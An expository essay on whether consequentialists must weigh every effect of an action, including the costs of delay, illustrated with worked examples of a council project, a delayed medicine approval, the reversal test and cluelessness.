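# Must a consequentialist weigh every effect of an action, including the costs of delay?

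## What the standard says

Consequentialism is the view that whether an action is right depends only on its consequences. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, on which the consequences that matter are happiness and suffering. Consequentialists disagree about what makes a life go well, among other things, but in the standard form of the theory they add up the good an action would bring about, subtract the bad, and compare the result with that of each alternative. People who argue about policy often count only some of the effects. A supporter names one great benefit, or an opponent one great harm, and treats the matter as settled. This omission matters a great deal when someone proposes to slow down or regulate a powerful technology, because delay has bad effects of its own that are easy to leave out.

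A small example, with invented units of well-being, shows how the partial sum goes wrong. A town council has money for one project this year, a by-pass or a clinic. The by-pass would save 900 drivers time every day, a gain of 0.1 units each. It would also run behind thirteen houses, and each household would lose 5 units to noise and fumes. The clinic would help 100 patients by half a unit each, but the building work would take 10 units in all from its neighbours. The council could also leave the money in the bank, which for simplicity changes nothing.

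| Action | Good | Bad | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-pass | 90 | 65 | +25 |
| Clinic | 50 | 10 | +40 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The by-pass is the wrong choice because its net benefit is 15 units lower than that of the best alternative, even though it has the largest gross benefit, helps the most people and does more good than harm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* calls the rule behind this verdict act consequentialism. An act is right if and only if its net good, which is all the good minus all the bad for everyone, is greater than that of any incompatible act the agent could have done on that occasion. Two acts are incompatible if the agent cannot do both. If the council could afford both projects, building both would be another option, and building the by-pass alone would be right only if it produced more net good than that option too.

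V(A) is the total good minus the total bad that would come of doing A. Under the net-difference standard, an agent should judge A by V(A) − V(B) for every alternative B. If A is the by-pass and B is the clinic, V(A) − V(B) = 25 − 40 = −15.

### Bentham, Sidgwick and Moore

Bentham set out a procedure for this summing in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He held that the value of a pleasure or pain to one person varies with its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Judging an act also requires asking whether the pleasure is likely to bring more pleasures after it (its fecundity) and to stay free of pains (its purity). The assessor starts with one person, lists the pleasures and pains that the act seems to produce at first and those it seems to produce later, and strikes a balance. The assessor then does the same for every other person whose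 interests the act touches and adds up the balances. The total gives the general good or evil tendency of that single act. Bentham's steps include no comparison with other acts, so a council that applied them only to the by-pass would find a good tendency and might stop there.

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, defined right conduct as whatever will produce the greatest happiness on the whole, counting everyone whose happiness it affects. By greatest happiness he meant the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain, with each amount of pain cancelling an equal amount of pleasure. He recognized that this assumes every pleasure and pain has a quantity that one can weigh, at least roughly, against any other. Without that, he wrote, trying to make the sum as large as possible would be "a mathematical absurdity". He counted all sentient beings, including animals. He also counted people not yet born,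 because the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. He thought the only reason to treat effects on later generations differently was that they are less certain.

Neither Bentham nor Sidgwick thought people should add up the effects of every act before doing it. Bentham said so directly, and Sidgwick observed that the end that supplies the criterion of right conduct need not be the end people consciously aim at. Both were offering a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an action right. Such a criterion is compatible with a quite different decision procedure, or method for choosing what to do. But Sidgwick did not think the roughness of real calculations excused carelessness, and he thought people would reason more accurately if they kept the exact form of the calculation in mind.

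G. E. Moore reached the same comparison from the meaning of the word "duty" in the chapter *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that to call an action our duty is to claim that it has a unique value. This cannot mean that the action is the only valuable thing in the world, because then every dutiful act would be the only valuable thing. It cannot mean that the action is the most valuable thing either, for a similar reason. Moore concluded that it must mean the whole world will be better if we do the action than if we do anything else. Our duty is therefore the action that "will cause more good to exist in the Universe than any possible alternative".

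On this account, V(A) includes both the value of the act itself and the value of its effects, and neither has special standing. Moore's example was the maxim that justice should be done though the heavens fall. He argued that anyone who accepts it has to hold that the universe gains more from the justice than it loses by the falling of the heavens. That might be true, but it is a claim about the balance of gains and losses, and pointing to a great good, even justice, is not enough to establish it.

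In *Ethics* (1912), Moore set out the utilitarian theory at length before criticising it. He was careful about a phrase that still causes confusion, writers' statement that the right action is the one that "causes more pleasure". Taken literally, this is false, because an action may produce far more pleasure than a better one if it also produces far more pain. The best action available may also do more harm than good, if every alternative is worse.

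According to Moore, when two actions tie for the highest balance, both are right and neither is a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia's wording requires a strictly greater balance, which, read literally, would make both wrong. Under Moore's version, which is better, A is right when V(A) − V(B) is zero or more for every alternative B, and a duty when it is above zero for every B.

### Effects that both actions share

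Taken literally, a demand to count every effect of an action looks hopeless. A little algebra makes it less so. Suppose that values simply add up, and that the effects of A and B overlap. Let S be the value of the effects they share, a the value of what only A brings about, and b the value of what only B brings about. Then

V(A) − V(B) = (S + a) − (S + b) = a − b.

When an agent chooses between two actions, "all effects" means all effects that differ between them. Anything that has already happened, including money already spent, is the same whatever the agent does now, so it doesn't affect the choice.

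But a council can safely leave out an effect only when it would occur under every option still open. Suppose that either building project would close the high street for a month and harm the shopkeepers by 30 units. The by-pass falls from +25 to −5 and the clinic from +40 to +10. The gap between them is still 15, so a council choosing only between the two can ignore the shopkeepers. A council that might also build nothing has to count them, because building nothing keeps the street open. The by-pass would have been 25 units better than building nothing, but with the harm to the shopkeepers included it is 5 units worse.

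The effects left after cancelling may also be large. Moore pointed out that any action has some effects that no other action has, and that, for all anyone knows, the universe will be different forever afterwards.

The algebra fails when the value of a whole differs from the sum of the values of its parts. Moore called such wholes organic unities. His first illustration, in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, was the awareness of a beautiful object. The object unseen is worth little, and bare awareness is often worth little, yet the two together are worth a great deal. Punishment shows more clearly why this is a problem for cancelling. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, reports Moore's view that a criminal's suffering can combine with the earlier crime into a whole that is less bad than the crime left unpunished. In invented numbers, the crime might be worth −40, the suffering by itself −10,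 and the two together −30. The crime is past, so it is common to punishing and not punishing. If it is cancelled, punishment looks worse by 10, but if it is counted, punishment is better by 10, because the total is −30 rather than −40.

*On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on the principle that a whole can differ in value from the sum of its parts, and Heathwood describes a way to keep simple addition in some of the awkward cases. For example, malicious pleasure at another's pain seems to make things worse, though pleasure is supposedly good. One can reply that "being pleased" has no value apart from what the person is pleased about, so there was never a good part to add. If that reply fails, the net-difference standard still holds in a different form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes consequentialists who, instead of adding up separate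 effects, compare the entire world that would follow from an action with the world that would follow without it.

### What the duty to weigh everything rests on

The Stanford Encyclopedia separates classic utilitarianism into eleven claims and notes that most pairs of them are logically independent, so a philosopher can drop one and keep the rest. A consequentialist can reject several of them and still have to weigh every effect. One is hedonism, the claim that only pleasure is good in itself. David Cummiskey stresses in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) that consequentialism is not committed to any particular theory of the good, and Moore counted beauty and knowledge as goods alongside pleasure.

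The obligation to count all the effects does not depend on the maximising claim that only the best available action will do. Some consequentialists ask only for enough good, and others only rank actions as better or worse, but both need to know how much good each action does on balance.

Equal consideration is the claim that a benefit matters equally, whoever receives it. Prioritarians reject this claim and give extra weight to people who are badly off. In Cummiskey's example, two people could both live at level 5, or one could live at 4 and the other at 8. A prioritarian may still prefer the unequal outcome if the gain of 3 to one person outweighs the loss of 1 to the other, even after the loss is given extra weight. This weighting changes how much each effect counts but does not exclude any effect.

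According to total consequentialism, rightness depends on the total net good. "Total" means that the sum matters rather than the average per person. This makes a large difference when an action changes how many people there are, but it doesn't affect the duty to weigh every effect, because working out an average also requires counting everybody. The duty does depend on the word "net", because negative utilitarians hold that only pain and other evils count. A negative utilitarian on the council would compare 65 units of harm from the by-pass with 10 from the clinic and none from the bank, and would leave the money where it is. A well-known objection is that this view seems to imply that a government should painlessly kill everyone it can, since the dead feel no pain. Still, the view gives those who hold it a principled reason to ignore benefits, which people who count both goods and evils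 don't have.

The other main claim is universality, the view that rightness depends on the consequences for all people or sentient beings. Suppose that a councillor cares only about the 900 drivers, and that 30 of the clinic's patients are drivers, who would gain 15 units between them. She would favour the by-pass by 90 units to 15. She still judges actions only by their consequences, so on a broad definition she is a consequentialist. So is an egoist, who counts only effects on himself. Some philosophers define the term more narrowly and require that the ranking of outcomes not depend on who is doing the ranking, which excludes the egoist. Under either definition, the councillor has given up universality, so she has no ground for telling the thirteen households that the by-pass is best overall.

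Even though the councillor counts only the drivers' interests, she must still count their losses. If the by-pass brought them more accidents as well as shorter journeys, she would have to subtract the accidents. Limiting whose interests count is a moral position she can defend, but counting those people's gains while leaving out their losses is a mistake by her own standard.

### Chances, forgone options and people who may never exist

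The council in the example knew what each project would do, but real agents have only probabilities. The usual way to account for these is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes the parallel notion of expected utility as a weighted average over an act's possible outcomes. Suppose the clinic helps nobody unless it can recruit a doctor, and the chance of that is 60 per cent. Its expected benefit is 0.6 × 50 = 30. Subtracting the 10 units of disruption, which are certain, leaves 20, which is less than the by-pass's total. At 70 per cent the two projects tie. An uncertain effect still counts in the sum, but for less than it would if it were certain. Whether rightness depends on expected or actual results is a separate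 dispute.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that an agent gives up by choosing as she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example, though it doesn't use the term. Someone whose old shoes are dirty but serviceable can spend $100 on a new pair or give the $100 to a charity that will use it to save a life. Although the price of the shoes is $100, their opportunity cost is the life that the donation would save. In the council's original choice, the by-pass is worth +25, but its opportunity cost is the clinic's balance of 40, so building it could be a mistake. When B is the best alternative to A, the subtraction V(A) − V(B) already includes the opportunity cost, so deducting it again would count it twice.

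Another question is whether effects on people who do not exist yet, and may never exist, count. On a person-affecting view, in the narrow sense used from here on, only effects on people who already exist count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* defines the person-affecting intuition more broadly, as the idea that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* uses the term for a family of views on which the moral weight of someone's welfare depends on when, or whether, that person exists. These views typically imply that, other things equal, nobody is ever required to create extra people.

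On an impersonal view, the good in a possible life also counts, whoever would live it. Sidgwick took this view of population, arguing that if extra people would be happy on the whole, we should weigh their happiness against what everyone else loses by their arrival. He concluded that the best population size is the one at which the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest. By that rule, a population of 150 people at happiness level 6, a total of 900, is better than one of 100 people at level 8, a total of 800.

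The choice between these views can reverse a verdict even when every other number stays the same. Suppose the by-pass opens land for housing, and a couple who move there have a child who would otherwise never have existed. On the narrow person-affecting view, the child's life adds nothing to the sum, and the clinic is still better by 15 units. On the impersonal view, the by-pass is better if the child's life is worth more than 15 units.

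## Compared with what?

The council counted doing nothing as zero in its table, so the by-pass looked like a gain of 25. If the council had already promised the clinic and counted that as zero instead, the same road would have looked like a loss of 15. Both descriptions are correct, but they use different baselines. A baseline is the course of events we compare an action with when we call its effects gains or losses.

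### One delay as a cost and as a benefit

Suppose a new medicine would save 500 lives a year for ten years, until a better treatment makes it obsolete. A regulator can approve it now, in two years, or never. For now, assume the medicine has no side effects.

| Decision | Lives saved | Compared with approval now | Compared with no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 5,000 | 0 | +5,000 |
| Approve in two years | 4,000 | −1,000 | +4,000 |
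| Never approve | 0 | −5,000 | 0 |

The delay leads to 1,000 more deaths than immediate approval and 4,000 fewer than no approval. Changing the baseline shifts every option's total by the same amount, which cancels out when we compare any two options, just as shared effects do.

Comparing all the options therefore removes the need for a baseline. If someone looks only at the middle row, their choice of baseline can make the delay look good or bad. A regulator who is free to approve the medicine today can't defend the delay by pointing to the 4,000 lives it saves compared with a ban. But if parliament will ban the medicine unless the regulator promises two more years of tests, immediate approval isn't an option, and 4,000 is the right figure for the lives the delay saves.

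Some philosophers hold a temporal account of harm, on which people are harmed when they end up worse off than they were before. On the more prominent counterfactual account, people are harmed when they end up worse off than they would otherwise have been. Unruh, in a doctoral thesis, defends the temporal account as one part of a hybrid view. Suppose a patient's illness stays the same for two years, and the medicine would have cured her. She is no worse off than she was before, but she has lost two years of health compared with immediate approval. The comparison with immediate approval is the one that matters to the regulator's choice, because her past is the same under every option. She can still count as harmed on Unruh's hybrid view, which also treats ill-being as a harmed condition.

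Baselines affect people's choices even when the facts are identical. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord 2006) describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. One group of subjects could save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72 per cent preferred the certain option. Another group could accept 400 certain deaths or take a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22 per cent of them preferred the certain option, although it was the same as the first group's. The expected number of deaths was 400 under every option. The word "saved" suggests a comparison with everyone dying, and the word "die" suggests a comparison with nobody dying.

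### Whether an action can be good in itself

The American philosopher Alastair Norcross argued in *Good and bad actions* (1997) that consequentialists cannot give a satisfactory account of good actions by asking whether the world is better than it would have been without the action. Replying to critics in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), he discusses someone at a control panel who presses button 99 and causes a victim terrible pain. Each lower button would have caused less pain, down to none for button 0. If the person had pressed nothing, the victim would have suffered slightly more. Pressing button 99 therefore left the victim slightly better off than doing nothing would have. Hardly anyone would say the person did the victim a favour, because button 0 was just as easy to press.

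Ben Eggleston defends the usual way of talking in *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025). As Norcross reports his view, an act harms people if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had exercised no agency, either by staying inactive or by not being there. Norcross replies by adding a bystander who would have taken over the panel and pressed 0 if the agent had been absent. Pressing 99 then helps the victim compared with the agent's inactivity but harms the victim compared with the agent's absence, so at most one of these baselines can give the true meaning of "harm".

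Eggleston accepts that pressing 99 can count as a benefit, but he denies that this excuses it. Norcross thinks this concedes the main point, because an agent who knows what every button does gets no further help in choosing from learning that 99 counts as a "benefit". He concludes that harm has no role in fundamental moral thinking. He suggests that in ordinary speech "harm" means leaving someone worse off than an appropriate alternative would have, and that the conversation determines which alternative is appropriate. Eggleston objects that people take the word to depend on the act and its effects, not on who is talking about it. Norcross answers that people once thought the standards for "polite" were universal too. Their disagreement about the word doesn't affect the ranking of the buttons.

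Norcross also argued in 1997 that, strictly speaking, a consequentialist cannot say that one action is better than another performed by a different person or at a different time. Suppose that one regulator approves the medicine after two years when she could have approved it at once, and another approves it after five years because the law allowed nothing sooner. The first regulator saves more lives, but the second makes the best choice open to him. A consequentialist can rank each decision against that regulator's own alternatives, but not against the other regulator's decision. Norcross thinks consequentialism is stronger once its defenders accept this.

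### The best, the good enough and the better

Consequentialists disagree about where to draw the line between right and wrong in a ranking of actions. Maximising consequentialists count anything less than the best available action as wrong. Satisficing consequentialists require only that an action do enough good. Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, rejects both standards. On his scalar view, some actions are better than others by larger or smaller amounts, and there is no further fact about which of them morality demands.

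In his example about charitable giving, the line between right and wrong for both Smith and Jones is a gift of $10,000. Smith is hesitating between $9,000 and $10,000, and Jones between $7,999 and $9,000. A utilitarian who has time to persuade only one of them should go to Jones, because persuading him would raise an extra $1,001, while persuading Smith would raise an extra $1,000. If crossing the line mattered in itself, she should go to Smith. Norcross makes a similar point about good and bad states of affairs, although he thinks utilitarians can draw that line naturally, by asking whether the experiences in a world add up to more or less than zero. One god is choosing between a world worth +1 and a world worth −1, and another between +1 and +1 billion. Anyone who could advise only one of them should advise the second, even though only the first god's choice crosses zero.

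Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, replies that absolute properties like rightness can depend on properties that come in degrees, and that Norcross has not shown that every threshold must be arbitrary. He adds that this kind of argument shows only that consequentialists don't care about permissibility. That seems correct, since the utilitarian can have a reason to visit Jones even if only Smith can cross the threshold. But her reason does suggest that she should not use the threshold to decide how to spend her time.

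The three views require somewhat different work. A maximiser has to know the net good of every alternative, or at least enough to be sure that none beats the one she picks. A satisficer can stop looking once she finds an action whose net good is high enough. Someone with a scalar view judges how much better one option is than another, and for her further improvement always matters.

Critics of satisficing object that it permits people to make things worse for no reason. Suppose that saving 3,500 lives counts as good enough. The regulator may then delay approving the medicine for two years on a whim, although approving it now would save another 1,000 people and require no sacrifice from her. A satisficer can reply by letting the threshold depend on how much the agent would have to sacrifice to do better. In a version Norcross describes, a doctor need not risk his life by travelling to a village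 with an epidemic, but he must send a box of tablets if that would save the villagers.

This reply deals with the regulator, but it leaves satisficing close to maximising. Whenever the agent can do more good without sacrificing anything, she must now do the most good she can. When doing more good would require a sacrifice, the theory needs a rule for how many lives a given sacrifice is worth. Otherwise it will permit her to leave a thousand people to die to save herself an afternoon. The permission to do less than the best also helps public officials very little, since their decisions mostly involve other people's sacrifices.

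### Deaths caused and deaths allowed

Now suppose that the medicine does cause a rare reaction, which will kill 100 people over the next two years if the regulator approves it now. Two more years of testing would show doctors how to prevent the reaction, but 1,000 people would die in the meantime because they couldn't get the medicine. Many people feel that the regulator would cause the 100 deaths, while the disease would cause the 1,000. A consequentialist counts both in the same way and concludes that waiting would lead to 900 more deaths.

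A death takes the same years from the person who dies, whether a medicine caused it or a regulator could have prevented it. How people die can still matter because of its further effects. If the 100 deaths frightened patients away from other medicines, the consequentialist would count the resulting illness against approval.

Most people don't think about killing this way. *Consequentialism and its critics* describes common-sense morality as a set of constraints, mostly against harming others in certain ways, and a freedom to do as one likes within them. The standard example used to support these constraints is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs. The killing would save a net four lives, but nearly everyone thinks it would be monstrous.

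Frances Kamm, a leading defender of constraints of this kind, asked in a 2024 lecture whether someone who would otherwise kill many people may kill fewer instead, even if someone who would otherwise only let many people die may not. A driver whose lorry is about to hit five people might be allowed to steer towards one, although the surgeon may not kill the visitor to save five. Both choices are between one death and five, so if the verdicts differ, the number of deaths cannot explain why. Kamm also asked whether only some ways of coming to harm people for a greater good are consistent with proper respect for them.

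The best argument for the opposing view appeals to respect. The surgeon treats the visitor's body as a supply of parts. If others may take the visitor's life whenever doing so produces more good overall, he has no real claim to it. The distinction between doing and allowing also protects the people who act. Without it, anyone who spends money on a holiday instead of saving a stranger seems as bad as a killer, and people would have very little room to lead their own lives.

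Consequentialists often answer, correctly, that surgeons who killed visitors would soon destroy public trust in hospitals. But the killing still looks wrong if a critic stipulates that nobody will ever find out. A better answer questions whether killing matters in itself. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that X has tricked a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that will kill the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Parfit thinks that Y should do it, and that it is "morally irrelevant" that Y is the one who kills.

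Parfit's case is persuasive, but only because the man is about to die anyway and Y's act is not worse for him. The surgeon's visitor would have lived. To extend the argument to his case, the consequentialist has to ask why anyone who thinks killing is especially bad should accept a rule that can lead to more of it. A constraint would forbid killing one person even to stop five other murders, and the five victims have the same claim not to be killed as the one. Defenders reply that a constraint concerns what each agent owes to each person, so it doesn't require anyone to minimize violations. Neither side has an argument here that the other must accept.

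But the medicine is an easier case than the surgeon. The people who might suffer the reaction also stand to benefit from the treatment, and they can refuse it. Withholding approval is also not a plain case of letting people die, because a regulator who forbids the sale of a medicine stops doctors and patients from using it. So someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it does not automatically have a reason to prefer the delay.

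### The reversal test

Some of the appeal of waiting may come from habit. Bostrom and Ord cite evidence of omission bias, in which people prefer a more harmful outcome of inaction to a less harmful outcome of action, even where no moral constraint seems to apply. They give more attention to status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. In one study, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group that already had much more reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with poor service, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep what they had, and only 5.8 per cent chose the service that the first group had.

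The reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks that raising some quantity would have bad consequences overall, and that lowering it would too, they have to explain why the present level can't be improved in either direction. Of all the levels a quantity could have, only a few are likely to be better than those on either side. If they can't explain it, there is reason to suspect this bias. Bostrom and Ord's example is a safe treatment that would make people more intelligent. Most people who oppose it would also oppose making people less intelligent. Together, these views imply that human intelligence is already at or near its best level.

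A rule about testing medicines is a more modest example. If the law requires six years of trials, an official who objects to both five years and seven should be able to say what is special about six. She may be able to answer that her predecessors chose six years by comparing the deaths from badly tested medicines with the deaths from waiting, which would explain why six is close to the best figure. The test is strongest when nothing has been pushing the quantity towards its best level. Bostrom and Ord similarly concede that evolution has probably given humans roughly the right ratio of heart size to body size. They doubt that it has done the same for intelligence, partly because a larger brain needs more food, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce.

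A person can also have good reason to keep the present level while admitting that it is not the best. The metric system is better than the American one, but the United States might lose more by switching than it would gain. Making everyone four inches taller would mean replacing clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit. Bostrom and Ord point out that transition costs are easy to exaggerate, because they arise only once and the benefits of a change may be permanent. A change may also be risky, but they argue that uncertainty alone is no reason to avoid it, because the results could be better than expected as well as worse. Uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses are greater than the expected gains.

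Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the double reversal test, to take account of these complications. Suppose that poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and that a safe and affordable therapy would permanently raise it by the same amount. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its old level unless somebody interferes. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent that. Bostrom and Ord infer that using the therapy would have been good even without the original poison.

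The inference depends on the therapy being safe and cheap. By the time the poison disappears, people have already paid for the therapy and run its risks. Their refusal to undo the gain shows that they would rather have it than not, but it doesn't show that the gain alone would have justified the expense and risk. If the therapy had killed one patient in a hundred, people might have accepted it to prevent brain damage but refused it as an improvement, and still not have wanted to poison the water afterwards.

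### When other people would act anyway

The regulator's decision settles whether patients get the medicine, but a single agent often has much less control. Suppose a company is deciding whether to manufacture the medicine, and a competitor would start a month later if the company declined. The company's factory may produce treatments that save 5,000 people, but the decision to build it saves only about 42, the number who would have died during the extra month. An AI company considering a pause while its rivals carry on has to make the same kind of estimate.

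In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", Parfit criticises the idea that each person in a group produces an equal share of the total result. Suppose four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 miners. If four people are already prepared to do this and a fifth joins them, her share is 20 lives, but her joining saves no one, and ten people she could have saved elsewhere die. In another case only four people are available, and one of them could save 50 people elsewhere. Her share of the miners is 25, so on the share view she should go, and the 100 miners die. Parfit argues that each person should compare all the benefits and losses that would follow from each of her possible actions, whoever else helps to cause them. By that rule, the fifth person should save the ten, and the person who could save 50 should help save the miners instead.

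By the same rule, each of the four people in the second rescue makes a difference of 100 lives, although they save only 100 between them. Each figure is the number of lives that would be lost if that one person stayed away. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* applies the point to charity, where a donor can be responsible for saving a whole life even when several other people's actions were also necessary. Adding up everyone's figures to get the total number of lives saved would count the same lives more than once.

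Replaceability also has limits as an excuse. Parfit imagines that X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and that either shot alone would have killed him. Given what the other does, neither makes any difference, yet it is absurd to say that neither does wrong. Parfit concludes that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts, and that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. This adds to the net-difference standard, under which X's shot makes no difference. A consequentialist who wants to avoid the addition can say that neither gunman was certain the other would hit, so each shot raised the chance of a death. That explains most real cases, but not one in which both gunmen were certain.

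Parfit restricts the group to the smallest set of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so that it doesn't grow without limit. Groups also matter where people need to co-ordinate. Two people may each be making the best choice given what the other is doing, although both would do better if they switched together. Parfit thinks an agent in this position should ask whether she could persuade the others to change. If she could, persuading them is one of her alternatives.

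The remaining mistakes concern effects that seem too small to matter. One is to ignore tiny chances. Parfit takes an estimate that a single vote in a large marginal state has a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and a population of 200 million. The expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is then

(average net benefit per American × 200 million) ÷ 100 million,

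or twice the average benefit. Voting is worthwhile if the average American would gain more than half of what the vote costs the voter and others. When an action affects only a few people, it may be reasonable to ignore a chance that small. A nuclear engineer who ignored a one in a million chance of failure in each of many components, every day, would soon have a disaster.

Ignoring small effects on large numbers of people is also a mistake. In an example of Parfit's, a commuter drives to work instead of taking the bus and delays a thousand other people by two seconds each. Together they lose more than half an hour, which may be much more than the driver saves.

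The fifth mistake Parfit identifies is ignoring effects that nobody can notice. In his example, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men, so each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint. Once the men have a tenth of a pint each, none of them can detect the next addition. If an undetectable change can never make thirst less painful, then none of the later pints helps, and a full pint relieves a man no more than a tenth of one. Parfit thinks this is absurd and concludes that pain can become slightly better or worse without anyone noticing.

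Others resist that conclusion, and Parfit tries not to rely on it. He imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse. Together they cause agony, so each acts wrongly as a member of the group, even if none harms anyone alone. A harder case is a single torturer who presses his button once when the victims are already in pain from natural causes. Parfit is inclined to think this torturer acts wrongly, but knows that many people disagree. If they are right, he says, the fifth mistake is only a special case of looking at single acts and ignoring what people do together.

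## Effects that are uncertain or unknowable

A commuter who makes a thousand people two seconds late can work out the total time they lose, but not everything that happens as a result. The delay may determine who catches a train and whom they meet on it, and the effects continue for as long as there are people. Consequentialism seems to require him to weigh all of this, which nobody could do.

### A drug that is certainly not the best

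The philosopher Frank Jackson raised the problem on a small scale in 1991 with a case that Mason quotes in *Objectivism and Prospectivism about Rightness*. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve it but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which.

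In *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, Feldman (2006) gives numbers for a slightly different version, in which the safe drug is sure to cure John but has uncomfortable side effects. He assumes the other two drugs are equally likely to be the perfect cure.

| Treatment | Possible results | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | +75 for certain | +75 |
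| Drug B | +100 or −100 | 0 |
| Drug C | +100 or −100 | 0 |
| Nothing | −50 for certain | −50 |

Jill should clearly prescribe A, unless she can wait for a test that would identify the cure. But she knows that A isn't the best drug, because one of the other two drugs, B or C, would do 25 units more good. Prescribing A is therefore certainly wrong if rightness depends on actual consequences, but right if it depends on expected consequences. B would have better expected consequences than A only if Jill were more than 87.5 per cent sure that B was the cure.

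Philosophers who judge acts by their actual consequences can separate wrongness from blame. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes and kills him. On this view Alice acted wrongly, but nobody should blame her, because she couldn't have foreseen the crash. This answer is much harder to accept in Jackson's case, because Jill knows her act is "wrong" while she is writing the prescription, and any sensible colleague would still tell her to write it. Jackson concluded that a guide to action must be "present to the agent's mind" (quoted in Heydari Fard 2018, *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*).

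Expected value also depends on whose probabilities are used. On Jackson's account, as Heydari Fard explains it, they are the agent's actual degrees of belief. This standard can excuse carelessness. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Bob, who gives his children a rotten hamburger because he isn't paying attention. He doesn't foresee that it will make them sick, although he easily could have. A standard based on Bob's beliefs excuses him, but one based on what he could reasonably have foreseen does not. The second standard is better for anyone whose job includes finding things out.

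Feldman thinks that using expected value instead of actual value makes the agent's task harder. Jill would need to know everything that will follow from an option to find its actual value. Finding its expected value would require her to know everything that might follow, and the value and probability of each possibility. She also has far more than four options, since Feldman found that American doctors can prescribe at least 24,000 drugs, in various doses and combinations.

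Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), points out that an agent needs only the difference in expected value between two options, and can find it without knowing the expected value of either. Any outcome that is equally likely under both options cancels out, just as shared effects do when the results are certain. This removes most of the possible outcomes from the comparison, but it doesn't help with the 24,000 drugs. Jill has to rely on what she learned in training, which is that nearly all of them do nothing for skin complaints.

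### Lenman's objection

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that we have no idea what the long-run effects of our actions will be, and that these are likely to be far larger than the effects we can foresee. He inferred that we have no idea what consequentialism gives us reason to do. He concluded that consequentialism is not an adequate moral theory, because an adequate theory has to guide us.

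Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out an argument against consequentialism based on the Holocaust. Hitler's decision to begin it changed which people were later born, and so everything those people and their descendants would ever do. If consequentialism is true, it is almost impossible to tell whether he acted wrongly. Since we can tell that he did, the argument concludes that consequentialism is false.

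Ordinary actions also change who exists. In an example from Greaves, someone stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes where both of them are for the rest of the day, so they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a change of a few seconds makes it overwhelmingly likely that a different sperm will fertilise the egg. A different child is then born, who lives a different life and has different descendants.

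Moore hoped that effects would fade with time, and the Australian utilitarian J. J. C. Smart compared them to the ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. If that were true, an agent could ignore the distant ones. Greaves's example makes it hard to believe, because the number of people whose identity depends on the helper's decision is likely to grow from one generation to the next. The MIT notes include the reply that history may be less fragile than this, and that the Holocaust might have happened even if Hitler had never been born. That may be right about some major events, but the argument doesn't depend on them, since the good and harm that one ordinary person does in a lifetime usually outweigh the benefit of a little help with crossing a road.

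Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to show why an action's unforeseen good and bad effects probably won't cancel out. Suppose that an action has n distant effects, and that each is independently as likely to be worth +1 as −1. Some of them will cancel, but the typical size of the total grows with the square root of n. With a hundred effects the total is on average about 8 units away from zero, and with a million effects about 800. An act of kindness worth one unit would almost certainly make a smaller difference than its unforeseen effects.

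### Cancelling in expectation

But the commuter and the helper have to choose before any of these effects happen. Helping the old lady might lead to an additional murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. Not helping her might do the same, by an equally plausible chain of events. If the helper thinks the dictator is equally likely either way, that possibility doesn't change the difference in expected value between helping and walking on. Greaves argues that this holds for every unforeseeable effect of this kind.

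Suppose the foreseeable benefit of helping is 1 unit, and the unforeseeable difference between helping and not helping follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 units. The chance that helping will turn out better than not helping is then about 50.04 per cent, but the expected gain from helping is still 1 unit. The helper therefore has a good reason to help, despite knowing almost nothing about which choice will have the better results.

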